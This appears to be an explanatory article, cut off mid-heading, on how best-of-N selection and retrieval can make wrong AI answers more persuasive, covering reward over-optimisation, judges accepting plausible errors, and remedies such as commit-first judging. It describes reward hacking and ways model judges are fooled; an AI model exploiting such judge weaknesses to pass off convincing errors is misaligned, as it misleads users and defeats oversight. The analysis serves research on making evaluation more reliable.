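# How best-of-N sampling and retrieval affect the persuasiveness of flawed AI answers

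## How answers are selected and supplied with sources, and how persuasiveness is measured

A language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time, drawing each fragment from a range of likely continuations. Training sets the numbers inside the model, called its weights, which normally stay fixed once the model is in use. Developers can still change what a user receives through inference-time techniques, which alter the steps between the question and the answer. Two such techniques are widely used. In best-of-N sampling, a system drafts N answers and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents and gives them to the model, which can use them in its answer.

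Developers use best-of-N sampling and retrieval to get better answers. But these methods can also make an answer more convincing without making it better, which matters most when the answer is wrong. A reader who would have doubted an ordinary draft may accept the best-scoring one, or one with links under it. Persuasiveness here means how far an answer moves the person or model judging it towards its conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is true.

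### From several drafts to one answer

A Google guide for website owners uses the example question of how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds. Models choose their words partly at random, so four attempts at this question will usually produce four different answers. Suppose one answer is to pull the weeds by hand and reseed the bare patches, and another is to use a herbicide that kills broad-leaved weeds but spares grass. A third is to spray glyphosate over the whole lawn, with a confident explanation that grass blades shed the chemical while weeds absorb it. The fourth rambles and stops. The third answer is wrong because glyphosate kills grass too.

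A scoring model, the selector, then takes the question with each draft and returns a score. If the glyphosate draft gets 0.83 and the sensible herbicide draft 0.78, the system shows the glyphosate draft. The user sees only that answer, with no sign that there were others.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) define best-of-N as returning, for a question x and drafts y₁ to y_N, the draft with the largest r̂(x, y). Here r̂ is a learned estimate of quality, which they distinguish from the true quality, r*. In most real uses, nobody can observe r*. When someone can check an answer directly, for instance by running a program against tests, the system can pick a draft that passes. Otherwise it relies on r̂, and with a large N it may select a draft whose quality r̂ greatly overestimates, a problem known as over-optimisation.

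Candidate answers can be scored in several ways. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*, a newsletter article, quotes the AI developer Anthropic on three options: a majority vote among the attempts, a second copy of the model that checks the work, and a learned scoring function. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had the model that wrote the drafts check each one for correctness. According to *Time to REFLECT* (2026), many deployed systems already use model judges to pick the best of several candidates. Commercial products can also use extra computation of this kind for a single answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, in a setting that uses parallel computation when answering.

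It also matters what the selector has to look for. Zhao and colleagues' selector looked for correctness. Other researchers have selected for persuasion quite openly:

- Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a model to pick the most persuasive of up to 16 arguments.
- Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, drafted four arguments and had the model that wrote them choose the most persuasive.
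- Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's belief. It then chose among at least 12 drafts at every turn.

Persuasion selectors can be expected to favour convincing errors, but selectors that look for correctness can also favour them when they have no right answer to compare a draft with. Such a selector has only the draft's text and what it learned in training. Fluency, detail, internal consistency and agreement with what it has learned all raise the score. Selection helps because correct answers often have these qualities, but the glyphosate draft has most of them too. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, calls such a judge "reference-free" and argues that it scores plausibility, not correctness.

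This problem can be partly avoided. Zhou distinguishes a judge that simply scores the answer it is given from one that must first commit to its own answer and then compare the two. Under the second procedure, the judge accepts a wrong draft only if it has made the same mistake. That works for a sum with a single numerical answer, but it is harder to see how it would work for lawn advice, where two good answers may have little in common.

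The selector chooses an answer before anyone sees it. The judge then decides whether to accept that answer, or which of two sides to believe. A judge may be the gardener with the weedy lawn, a volunteer in an experiment or another model. In some experiments the same model is both selector and judge. Selection is then bound to raise acceptance to some degree, because the system has chosen the draft by the same standard the judge applies. Khan and colleagues guarded against this by also testing their arguments on judges whose preferences were not used in the selection.

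### From a question to an answer with links

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual steps of RAG. Before any question arrives, the operator splits a collection of documents into short, slightly overlapping passages and indexes them. When the lawn question comes in, a model turns it into search queries. Google's search engine sends several related queries at once, and Google gives "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals" as examples. The system then retrieves a broad set of passages (200 in the paper's sample code) and reranks them to put the most useful first. It removes duplicates and adds the remaining passages, with their web addresses and dates, to the model's input alongside the question. The model writes its answer from these passages and adds a citation to each claim.

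If the top passage comes from a gardening forum where someone strongly recommends glyphosate, the model may follow it faithfully and give the user the same bad advice as before, now with a link. No step has failed, because the passage is about weeds in lawns. Ranking by relevance, like the selector's score, doesn't check accuracy. Good retrieval therefore requires documents that are accurate and sufficient to answer the question, as well as relevant.

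Systems can also add links to an answer at different stages. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes systems that retrieve sources before writing, during writing, or afterwards to fit existing text. Retrieving them beforehand is the most common, at 58% of the surveyed approaches that rely on outside evidence. *C²-Cite* (2026) similarly distinguishes citation marks that the model writes along with the answer from sources that a second process traces later, for example from the model's internal signals. The links look alike to the reader, but a source that the system found afterwards played no part in producing the claim. Citation support, meaning whether the page backs the sentence that cites it, is a separate question in every case.

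A developer can also set up retrieval to favour a chosen conclusion. Dhole, Shu and Agichtein (2024), in *ConQRet*, built a system that argues for or against a given position on a controversial topic such as vaccination. A keyword search fetches documents, a language model reorders them under instructions that can favour those supporting the required side, and the model then writes the argument in a separate call. The selection can be one-sided even if every document is genuine. Dhole and colleagues separately evaluate whether the documents are relevant, whether the argument is based on them, and how good the argument is. None of these evaluations establishes that the argument is true, because it could be based on a misleading page.

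### Three effects that look alike from outside

Suppose a developer adds one of these techniques and users then accept more wrong answers than before. There are at least three possible explanations.

The same error may have become more convincing. The old system recommended glyphosate in one sentence, and the new one adds a mechanism, a dose and the best time of day to apply it. In that case, the system is wrong as often as before, but people catch its errors less often. To isolate this effect, an experimenter has to keep the judge fixed and look only at wrong answers, as Zhou does.

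Users may also accept more falsehoods because the output contains more errors, even if they are no more gullible than before. If retrieval brings in bad pages, the system may get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. The remedy in that case is to retrieve better documents, because teaching users to be wary of polished prose would not address the cause.

Readers may also trust an answer because it shows sources, even if its wording and number of errors are unchanged. Researchers can isolate this effect by showing people identical text with and without links. The links justify that trust only if the linked pages support the answer's claims, which most readers can check only by opening the pages.

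A single retrieved page can introduce an error, supply the details that make it sound right, and provide the link shown under the answer. A study that reports only how many people believed the final answer cannot separate these three effects.

### The measures

Most of the experiments on these questions report one or more of five quantities.

| Measure | Formula | Must the researcher know the right answer? |
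|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | answers accepted ÷ all answers | No |
| False-positive rate | wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers | Yes |
| Judge–truth gap | acceptance rate − share of answers that are correct | Yes |
| Win rate | questions on which the judge picks the speaker's answer ÷ all questions | No |
| Opinion change | average agreement after persuasion − average agreement in the control group | No |

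An invented example illustrates the measures in the first three rows. A system gives 100 answers, of which 40 are correct. The judge accepts 36 of the correct ones and 30 of the 60 wrong ones. The acceptance rate is 66%, the false-positive rate is 50%, and the judge–truth gap is 66 − 40 = 26 percentage points.

If the errors become more convincing, so that the judge accepts 45 of the 60 wrong answers, the false-positive rate rises to 75% and the gap to 41 points. Suppose instead that the system makes more errors than at the start, so that only 20 answers are correct, and the judge stays as strict as before. The judge then accepts 18 of the 20 correct answers and 40 of the 80 wrong ones. The gap still widens from its starting value, to 38 points, but the false-positive rate stays at 50%. The acceptance rate falls to 58%, although the judge accepts ten more wrong answers than at the start.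 A wide gap alone is therefore not enough to tell whether errors have become more convincing or more common.

A narrow gap is no guarantee either. Zhou gives the exact breakdown:

gap = (share wrong × false-positive rate) − (share correct × share of correct answers rejected)

False acceptances and false rejections can cancel out in the gap. A judge who accepts 20 of the 40 correct answers and 20 of the 60 wrong ones has a gap of zero but misjudges 40 of the 100 answers, so careful studies also report how often the judge rejects correct answers. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), which compares model judges with and without an answer key, reports both false acceptance and false rejection.

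Khan and colleagues measure a model's persuasiveness by its win rate, or how often the judge sides with it in a debate against another model. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they have the two models argue a set of questions, swap their sides and average the results. The model that wins more than half the time is the more persuasive. Sriraman and Block use "win rate" differently, to mean the chance that the selected answer beats an ordinary draft on quality, with ties counting half. A high win rate in their sense is a good sign if the quality score is the true one, but a high one before a judge shows only that the judge agreed.

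Experiments with people usually measure persuasiveness by opinion change. Hackenburg and colleagues asked British adults to rate their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation with a model, then compared the average rating afterwards with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. If the averages are 61 and 52 on a scale from 0 to 100, the effect is 9 percentage points. That could mean a small shift in nearly everyone or a large one in a few people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, which removes any effect of chatting itself. These measurements don't show whether the model's claims are true, and many political opinions have no right answer. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore checked the accuracy of the models' factual claims separately.

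### Free answers and assigned answers

In ordinary use, a model gives the answer it rates most likely to be right, and its mistakes are unintended. In many experiments, researchers instead tell the model to argue for an assigned answer, whether right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues call the first arrangement "open-role" and the second "assigned-role".

Assigned answers are standard in consultancy, where one model argues for an answer and the judge hears no opponent, and in debate, where two models argue for opposing answers. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. ran every consultancy question once for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one, so half of the arguments supported incorrect answers, however capable the model was. For the open version, Kenton et al. kept only the runs in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly.

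Whether the consultant is assigned an answer or chooses its own can change the result a great deal. A judge who believes everything the consultant argues will be right half the time if answers are assigned, but nine times in ten if the consultant chooses freely and is right that often. The choice also affects which questions get wrong answers. Assigned errors fall on easy and hard questions alike, and a judge may spot a falsehood about an easy one. When the consultant chooses, its errors probably fall more often on harder questions, as Kenton and colleagues suggest, and the judge is less likely to notice them there. Assigning answers could also understate how convincing a deliberate falsehood can be, because developers train most models to be honest, and a model may argue less forcefully for an answer it would not have given.

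*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy. Both hear only one side. However, the usual consultancy design, as described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), includes an even split between true and false, which no ordinary user faces. The gardener with a chatbot is closer to the open version of consultancy, while someone talking to a model that a campaign or a seller has instructed to take a side is closer to the assigned version.

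## What selection does to convincingness and to truth: the mathematics

Best-of-N sampling works the same way whether a model answers freely or argues for an assigned answer, because it selects by score alone. Its effect on convincingness is therefore fairly easy to calculate, but its effect on truth depends on how closely the ranking by score follows the ranking by quality, which is usually unknown.

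### The selection rule

Researchers often generate one pool of answers, score them all, and then calculate what best-of-N would have returned for different numbers of drafts. Arcadia Alignment, a group that uses this method to study debate between models, sets out the rule. Suppose the pool holds N drafts with distinct scores, ranked from 1 (the lowest score) to N (the highest). The system draws n drafts at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and returns the best of those it drew. It returns the draft ranked r with probability

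P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r−1)/N)ⁿ

Each draw lands on rank r or lower with probability r/N, so all n draws do so with probability (r/N)ⁿ. This includes the cases where every draw lands below rank r and the system returns a worse draft, which have probability ((r−1)/N)ⁿ. Subtracting this from (r/N)ⁿ gives the probability that the best draft drawn is the one ranked r.

In the lawn example, suppose the selector ranks the mistaken glyphosate advice first, the selective herbicide second, hand-weeding third, and the rambling answer last.

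| Draft | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glyphosate (wrong), rank 4 | 25% | 44% | 68% | 99% |
| Selective herbicide, rank 3 | 25% | 31% | 25% | 1% |
| Hand-weeding, rank 2 | 25% | 19% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| Rambling, rank 1 | 25% | 6% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

Two draws are enough to make the rambling answer rare, which is the benefit developers want. Going from four draws to 16 mainly shifts probability from the selective herbicide, a good answer, to the glyphosate draft. As n grows, the probability that the system returns the answer the selector scores highest approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

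Selection takes the top-ranked answer regardless of its margin over the next one. Glyphosate is chosen at 0.83 whether the second answer scores 0.78 or 0.10, so a slight misjudgement at the top of the ranking does as much damage as a gross one.

In live use, the model writes new drafts for each question, so there is no fixed pool. From here on, n is the number of drafts, the "N" in best-of-N. If we add one ordinary draft to the n candidates, each of the n + 1 drafts is equally likely to have the top score. The selected draft therefore outscores an ordinary one with probability n/(n+1), or 94% for 16 drafts. This calculation doesn't depend on what the drafts claim, so a judge with exactly the selector's preferences would favour the selected answer 94% of the time even if every draft were false.

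### A judge who accepts or rejects

Many judges only accept or reject an answer. Such a judge accepts all the correct answers except those it mistakenly rejects, plus the wrong ones it lets through. Subtracting the share of answers that are correct gives Zhou's breakdown of the judge–truth gap, written here with the false-negative rate for the share of correct answers that the judge rejects:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

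The false-positive rate can't exceed 1, and the subtracted part can't be negative, so the gap never exceeds 1 − accuracy. Zhou uses this bound to predict where a judge can be badly misled. The gap can be at most 5 percentage points for a model that is right 95% of the time, and at most 70 for one that is right 30% of the time. These accuracies are averages, so a model with 95% accuracy overall may be much less accurate on its hardest questions, where the bound is correspondingly looser.

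Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and a judge accepts 75% of its correct answers and 45% of its wrong ones. The model writes independent drafts, and the system returns a random one of those the judge accepts, or a random draft if the judge accepts none.

With one draft, the judge accepts 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.45 = 54% of answers. With n drafts, the judge accepts at least one with probability 1 − 0.46ⁿ. The last column of the table gives results for the same judge when every draft is wrong, as when a model is assigned a false answer.

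| Drafts | Accepted | Correct | Gap (points) | Accepted when every draft is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 30% | 24 | 45% |
| 2 | 79% | 36% | 43 | 70% |
| 4 | 96% | 41% | 55 | 91% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 42% | 58 | almost 100% |

Selection raises accuracy from 30% to at most 42%, because out of every 100 drafts the judge accepts 22.5 correct ones and 31.5 wrong ones. Drawing more drafts makes it more likely that the judge will accept at least one, but 58% of accepted drafts are still wrong. A judge that accepted only 5% of wrong answers instead of 45% would raise the ceiling. With 16 drafts, accuracy would then reach about 86%, about 13 points below the share of answers the judge accepts.

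Acceptance rises much faster than accuracy. With 16 drafts, the judge accepts practically every wrong answer that the system returns, compared with 45% with a single draft. Its standards haven't changed, but the wrong drafts it would have rejected no longer reach the user. With a single draft, the judge's verdict was informative, because accepted answers were right 42% of the time and rejected ones 16%. With 16 drafts, it no longer is, because the verdict is nearly always "accept".

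When every draft is wrong, accuracy stays at zero and selection only makes a false answer more likely to be accepted. The gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy then equals the acceptance rate.

The assumption that drafts are independent matters a good deal. If a model repeated the same mistake in all 16 drafts, the judge would give each the same verdict and selection would change nothing. Real drafts fall between independent and identical, but Zhou still measured a gap of 59 points with 16 drafts in a coding test that started from similar rates.

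### When more drafts make answers worse

In this example accuracy levels off but never falls, because the system treats all accepted drafts alike. Most selectors give finer scores, so they also rank the drafts this system would accept. With 1,000 drafts, the winner typically comes from around the top 0.1% by score, so the result depends on whether drafts that score this highly are good. If they aren't, generating more drafts makes the answers worse. This is over-optimisation, or reward hacking in much of the literature.

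Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with models from the GPT-3 family. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a large scoring model stand in for human judgement and called its score the "gold" score. They trained smaller scoring models to imitate it, used those as selectors, and checked the winners against the gold score. As the number of drafts grew, the gold score rose and then fell. It fitted the curve

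R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the selected answers with the model's ordinary ones, and for best-of-n it equals ln n − (n−1)/n. The number α sets how fast selection helps at first, and β how strongly the damage builds up. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts and then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

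The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at about 150 drafts, and 16 drafts give 90% of the peak gain. The gain would not fall to zero until about 24 million drafts. The divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of drafts, so the decline after the peak can be very slow, and a developer who tests only a few draft counts may miss it.

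Random error in the scores can't produce this decline by itself. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. A draft that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better than average, because noise accounts for the other point. Higher scores still mean better drafts on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to hard selection finding drafts unlike those the selector learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in its training examples, a selector may keep favouring length beyond the point where it helps.

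More training data and larger selectors reduced the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how strongly a developer should select, given the number of human comparisons the score is based on.

The gold score, however, measures approval, since it comes from a model that stands in for human judgement. If human raters prefer answers that only look right, a model trained on their choices will also score those answers higher, and Gao and colleagues say that their set-up doesn't capture this further source of error. Their curve shows when selection stops raising the gold score, but the answers could have started to become less true before that.

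### Rare drafts and the shape of the curve

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares over-optimisation to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, and in the same way, the selector has often overestimated the draft it scores highest.

A hypothetical case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is a polished falsehood that the selector rates above everything else, and the selector is otherwise perfect. It would misorder at most about one in 500 randomly drawn pairs of drafts, so it would score very well on most tests. The chance that the user sees the falsehood is 0.1% with one draft, 1.6% with 16, 63% with 1,000, and 99% with 5,000.

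Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a guarantee and a warning. They compare the average quality of the selected answers with that of a good reference model. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that the shortfall is at most

C/n + ε√n

where C measures how rarely the original model produces answers like the reference model's, and ε is the selector's typical error on ordinary drafts. More drafts shrink C/n, because a good answer is more likely to be among them. But more drafts also increase ε√n, because the selector has more chances to find its own mistakes. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss really does grow in this way, so a cleverer proof couldn't remove the warning.

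Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, as the number of drafts grows, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The theorem as stated covers any bounded measure of quality, which seems too broad. Suppose a draft is good only if its score is in the top 10% but not the top 1%, or in the top 0.01%. Best-of-30 then returns a good draft about 70% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 10%, and best-of-100,000 almost always, so quality turns twice. It is still reasonable to expect a single peak when quality rises with the score up to some level and then falls.

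Whether accuracy peaks at some number of drafts depends on the judge that selects among them. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) replaces the language model with a linear regression, which is simple enough to analyse mathematically. If the judge's standard for the right answer is close to the truth, error keeps falling as drafts are added. If it is far enough off, there is a best number of drafts, beyond which error can grow. This growth is more likely when the top-scoring draft is chosen more strictly. Halder and Pehlevan also found a best number of drafts when they ran real language models on school mathematics problems.

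Tests with checkable answers show declines of very different sizes. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) increased the number of drafts from a small Llama model to 512. On school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks far from what the selector handled well, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Huang and colleagues tested up to 8,192 drafts on similar school mathematics. With their smallest selector, accuracy ended 5.6% below ordinary drafts, but with their largest it ended 13.1% above. Even thousands of drafts can therefore be safe with a good enough selector, although a developer may not know in advance whether the selector is good enough for a particular question.

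### Optimal, but still possible to game

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can fall short of the best achievable average quality even with the best choice of N. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N is optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, for win rate, which is how often the selected answer is truly better than an ordinary draft. No other method that uses only sampled drafts and their scores can guarantee a much higher win rate.

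The two results differ mainly because they use different measures. Suppose ordinary drafts all have a quality of 50, and a selector returns an answer of quality 55 nine times out of ten and an answer of quality 0 the tenth time. Its win rate is 90%, but its average quality is 49.5, slightly worse than no selection. In the win rate, a disastrous answer counts as one loss, the same as a slightly worse one. Average quality is the better guide when a rare convincing error could do serious harm.

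When an answer can only be right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and both groups find that best-of-N works well if N is well chosen.

That condition explains how a method can be optimal and still be gamed. Sriraman and Block's guarantee for win rate allows a loss proportional to n × ε, where ε is now the share of pairs of ordinary drafts that the selector puts in the wrong order. If ε is 1%, and we again leave out constants and logarithms, the possible loss is 16 percentage points with 16 drafts. With 100 drafts it reaches 100 points, so the guarantee no longer limits the loss. To choose n well, developers need to know the selector's error rate, and measuring it requires true quality judgements that most of them don't have for every kind of question.

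### Pessimistic selection and its costs

Pessimistic selection methods try to limit the damage by trusting high scores less when they may be mistaken. Yu and colleagues do this by subtracting a penalty from each draft's score:

adjusted score = score − λ × uncertainty

One method estimates uncertainty by training a small network on ordinary answers to predict the selector's internal representation of each answer. The network predicts well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for unusual ones, so a large prediction error suggests that the selector is scoring an unfamiliar kind of answer. The system then returns the answer with the highest score after adjusting for this uncertainty.

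In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a word problem about laundry, the top-scoring draft out of 1,000 used neat numbered steps but took half of the wrong person's laundry and got the wrong result. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. They think the draft probably looked unusual because it ignored the required answer format. If so, the penalty lowered its rank because of its formatting, and a draft with the same mistake in the right format might have kept a high rank.

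With 512 drafts, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on school mathematics and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. But on BigBench-Hard, ignoring the selector's score and choosing the most familiar-looking draft gave 22.1%. Using the score lowered accuracy there, and the penalty could only partly offset the loss.

The extra computation is modest. The developer trains the small network once, without needing to know which answers are correct, and checking each draft takes about as much computation as scoring it. Setting λ is harder. A weak penalty barely helped on school mathematics, and the best value will differ between tasks and selectors.

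Huang and colleagues instead limit how much selection can favour any one draft. Their method calculates a cut-off score from a batch of drafts, then goes through the drafts and accepts each with a probability that depends on how far its score exceeds the cut-off. It returns the first draft it accepts. Once the developer has fixed the strength of the limit, adding drafts can't push average quality below a guaranteed level. Reaching the best guarantee takes more drafts than a well-tuned best-of-N would use, and the ideal limit depends on quantities the developer may not know. In tests with 8,192 drafts, the method avoided the losses that the weakest selector caused on school mathematics, and accuracy ended 0.9% above that of ordinary drafts. With the strongest selector, it did slightly worse than plain best-of-N, at 12.4% against 13.1%. Many of the differences between the two methods were too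 small to be statistically reliable.

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler method that returns a random draft from the top-scoring fraction. In the earlier case of a polished falsehood that makes up one draft in 1,000, choosing at random from the top 5% returns the falsehood about 2% of the time, however many drafts the system writes. Plain best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time. But random choice also passes over the best draft most of the time, even when the selector has identified it correctly. Someone also has to choose the fraction, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice where developers don't need protection against large n.

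A softer variant can select any draft but is more likely to select those with higher scores. Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for tuning it requires a sample of answers whose true quality is known. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the softer variant on robot-control models that chose among 75 candidate actions. The benefit was modest, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error.

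All these methods work best against errors in rare or unusual drafts, but many convincing errors appear in common, ordinary ones. The glyphosate advice reads like ordinary gardening advice, so a penalty for unfamiliar text might not affect it. In the worked example, the judge accepts 45% of ordinary wrong answers. If the system wrote 1,000 drafts and chose at random from the top 5%, the judge would accept practically all of its answers, and 58% of them would still be wrong.

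## Model judges choosing among drafts: experiments with checkable answers

The earlier example of a judge who accepts 45% of wrong answers assumed that drafts are independent and that every question is equally hard. Neither assumption holds for a real model, so experiments are needed to show how selection works in practice. The clearest experiments use questions whose answers a computer can check, because researchers can then compare the answers the judge accepted with the correct ones.

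### Sixteen programs for each problem

Zhou used 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote 16 programs for each problem and then judged them using only the problem and the code. Zhou ran all 1,920 programs against hidden tests, which check a program's output on sample inputs. For each problem, the system returned a random program from those the judge had accepted.

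With one program per problem, the judge accepted about 47% of the programs and 27% passed the tests, a judge–truth gap of 20 percentage points. With 16 to choose from, the judge accepted about 88% of the programs returned, but 29% passed, a gap of 58.8 points. The gap averaged 54.7 points when Zhou repeated the experiment with new sets of programs.

The tiny gain in accuracy is surprising, because in a separate check of single programs, the judge accepted about 88% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. If every problem had been equally hard, choosing at random among accepted programs would have raised the pass rate from about 30% to about 46%. The gain was probably smaller than that because the model solves easy problems nearly every time and hard ones almost never. A judge can then look fairly accurate by approving most programs for easy problems and fewer for hard ones, but that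 doesn't help it choose among 16 programs for the same problem.

Zhou then gave the same 1,920 programs to other judges, some of them under both a strict and a more lenient instruction.

| Judge | Gap with 16 drafts, strict instruction (points) | Lenient instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (wrote the programs) | 58.8 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | not tested |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52.2 | 63.7 |
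| Llama-3.1-8B | −10.6 | 72.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −9.4 | 15.5 |

A negative gap means that the judge accepts fewer programs than work. In the check of single programs, Llama rejected 90% of the correct ones under the strict instruction and accepted 92% of the wrong ones under the lenient one. Its gap of 72.2 points is close to the maximum possible when fewer than 30% of programs work. Rewording the instruction alone moved Llama's gap by 83 points, so a low gap under one instruction is weak evidence that the judge can recognise a working program.

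Combining judges helps, but only partly, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Three judges from two model families unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, while the best of the three alone accepted 26%. The 16% is 2.4 times the rate Zhou would expect if the judges' mistakes were unrelated. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checking, cites a finding that nine leading model judges together provide only about as much information as two independent ones. The review also reports that model judges tend to accept too many answers, with some exceptions. One specialised scoring model for mathematics accepted only 2% of wrong answers, but it rejected 39% of correct ones.

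Zhou found a similar gap in competition mathematics. Ministral-3-8B wrote 16 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME-2024, an American contest, and judged them under the strict instruction. The gap reached 34.8 points with 16 answers, but 21% of the answers hit the length limit and 32% had no readable final answer. For single answers, the gap was 14.3 points among complete, readable answers, and 9.0 points if the judge is assumed to reject all the others. Unreadable answers therefore don't explain the gap for single answers, but the figure for 16 answers is less certain than the one for programs.

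### Selection compared with training

Zhou's most striking numbers come from training, not best-of-N sampling. To keep accuracy low, Zhou had a Qwen3-4B model answer school mathematics questions without its usual reasoning. The model judged its own answers, and Zhou then trained it to favour the ones it had accepted. Over two rounds, the acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

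Training can teach a model to make errors it would rarely have made before, while selection can only pick from errors the model already makes. Judges from three model families all accepted 255 wrong answers produced after training, although at least one judge had rejected the earlier version of each. All three had rejected the earlier version of 117 of these answers. The 74-point gap after training is therefore a poor guide to what best-of-16 would do with the same model.

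### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the draft. On school mathematics answers from the trained model, a judge that was free to consult the draft while solving the problem accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to an answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even though the draft was still in view. The same judge could solve 93% of these problems unaided, so it already had the ability to catch most of the errors.

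This protection has a limit. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the draft, only its own mistakes can lead it to accept a wrong one, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those questions

The limit is 7% for a judge that is right 93% of the time, but 70% for one that is right 30% of the time, which offers little protection. Committing to an answer first can even make a weak judge worse, because it then judges the drafts against its own wrong answer, and drafts from the same or a similar model may well contain the same mistake.

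The programming experiment shows both effects. Zhou usually asked the judge to commit to a sketch of an algorithm, but required a complete program in a further test.

| Judge | Gap with 16 drafts, judging directly (points) | After committing to a sketch | After committing to a full program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | not tested | 30.8 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
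| Qwen3-14B | not tested | 22.5 | 19.7 |

The smallest judge mostly failed to solve the problems, and committing to its own solution first widened its gap. Committing first narrowed the 8B judge's gap by 15 points, but 60% of the gap remained, and the larger 14B judge did hardly any better. One reason is probably that two correct programs can look quite different, so the judge has to decide whether a draft does the same thing as its own solution, and the draft's plausibility can still influence that decision. The limit above applies only when answers match exactly, as numbers can.

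Committing first reduced the 8B judge's gap to zero with a single draft, so the remaining 22.7 points appeared only with selection. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out when there is one draft, but with 16 the system discards the rejected drafts, so nothing offsets the wrong acceptances.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the remedy with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs in each of 12 rounds, and the two best from each round served as starting points for the next. This applies more selection pressure than ordinary best-of-N, in which drafts don't build on earlier winners. Half of each program's score came from tests visible to the system and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed a set of hidden tests.

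One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals of numbers. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs were wrong but scored highly. The winning program merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the one from 3 to 4, although they don't touch. The judge found the line responsible, correctly described what it did, and gave it as a reason for full marks. When the judge committed to its own solution first, no wrong program scored highly in either run.

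On a second task, reading durations written as text, the judge's own solution was wrong, and the remedy raised the number of convincing failures from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The other two tasks were so easy that the first programs were already correct, so the evidence for the remedy comes from one task and the evidence against it from another.

Gozel also gave each judge three attempts at solving every task, which cost about 15 pence for the larger judge. Opus solved the interval task once in three attempts, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved it every time. Haiku was also much harder to fool on that task, with 4 convincing failures out of 96 when it judged drafts directly. A developer can therefore check cheaply whether a judge can do a task, and the bigger model isn't necessarily the better judge. The remedy may have worked for Opus partly by luck, since it might have failed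 if Opus had committed to one of its wrong solutions.

Few developers seem to use this remedy. Gozel examined 24 default judge set-ups from eight popular evaluation packages and found none that made the judge commit to an answer before seeing the draft. Nine had the judge work through the problem step by step with the draft in view, the approach that failed in Zhou's test.

### What an explanation adds to a wrong answer

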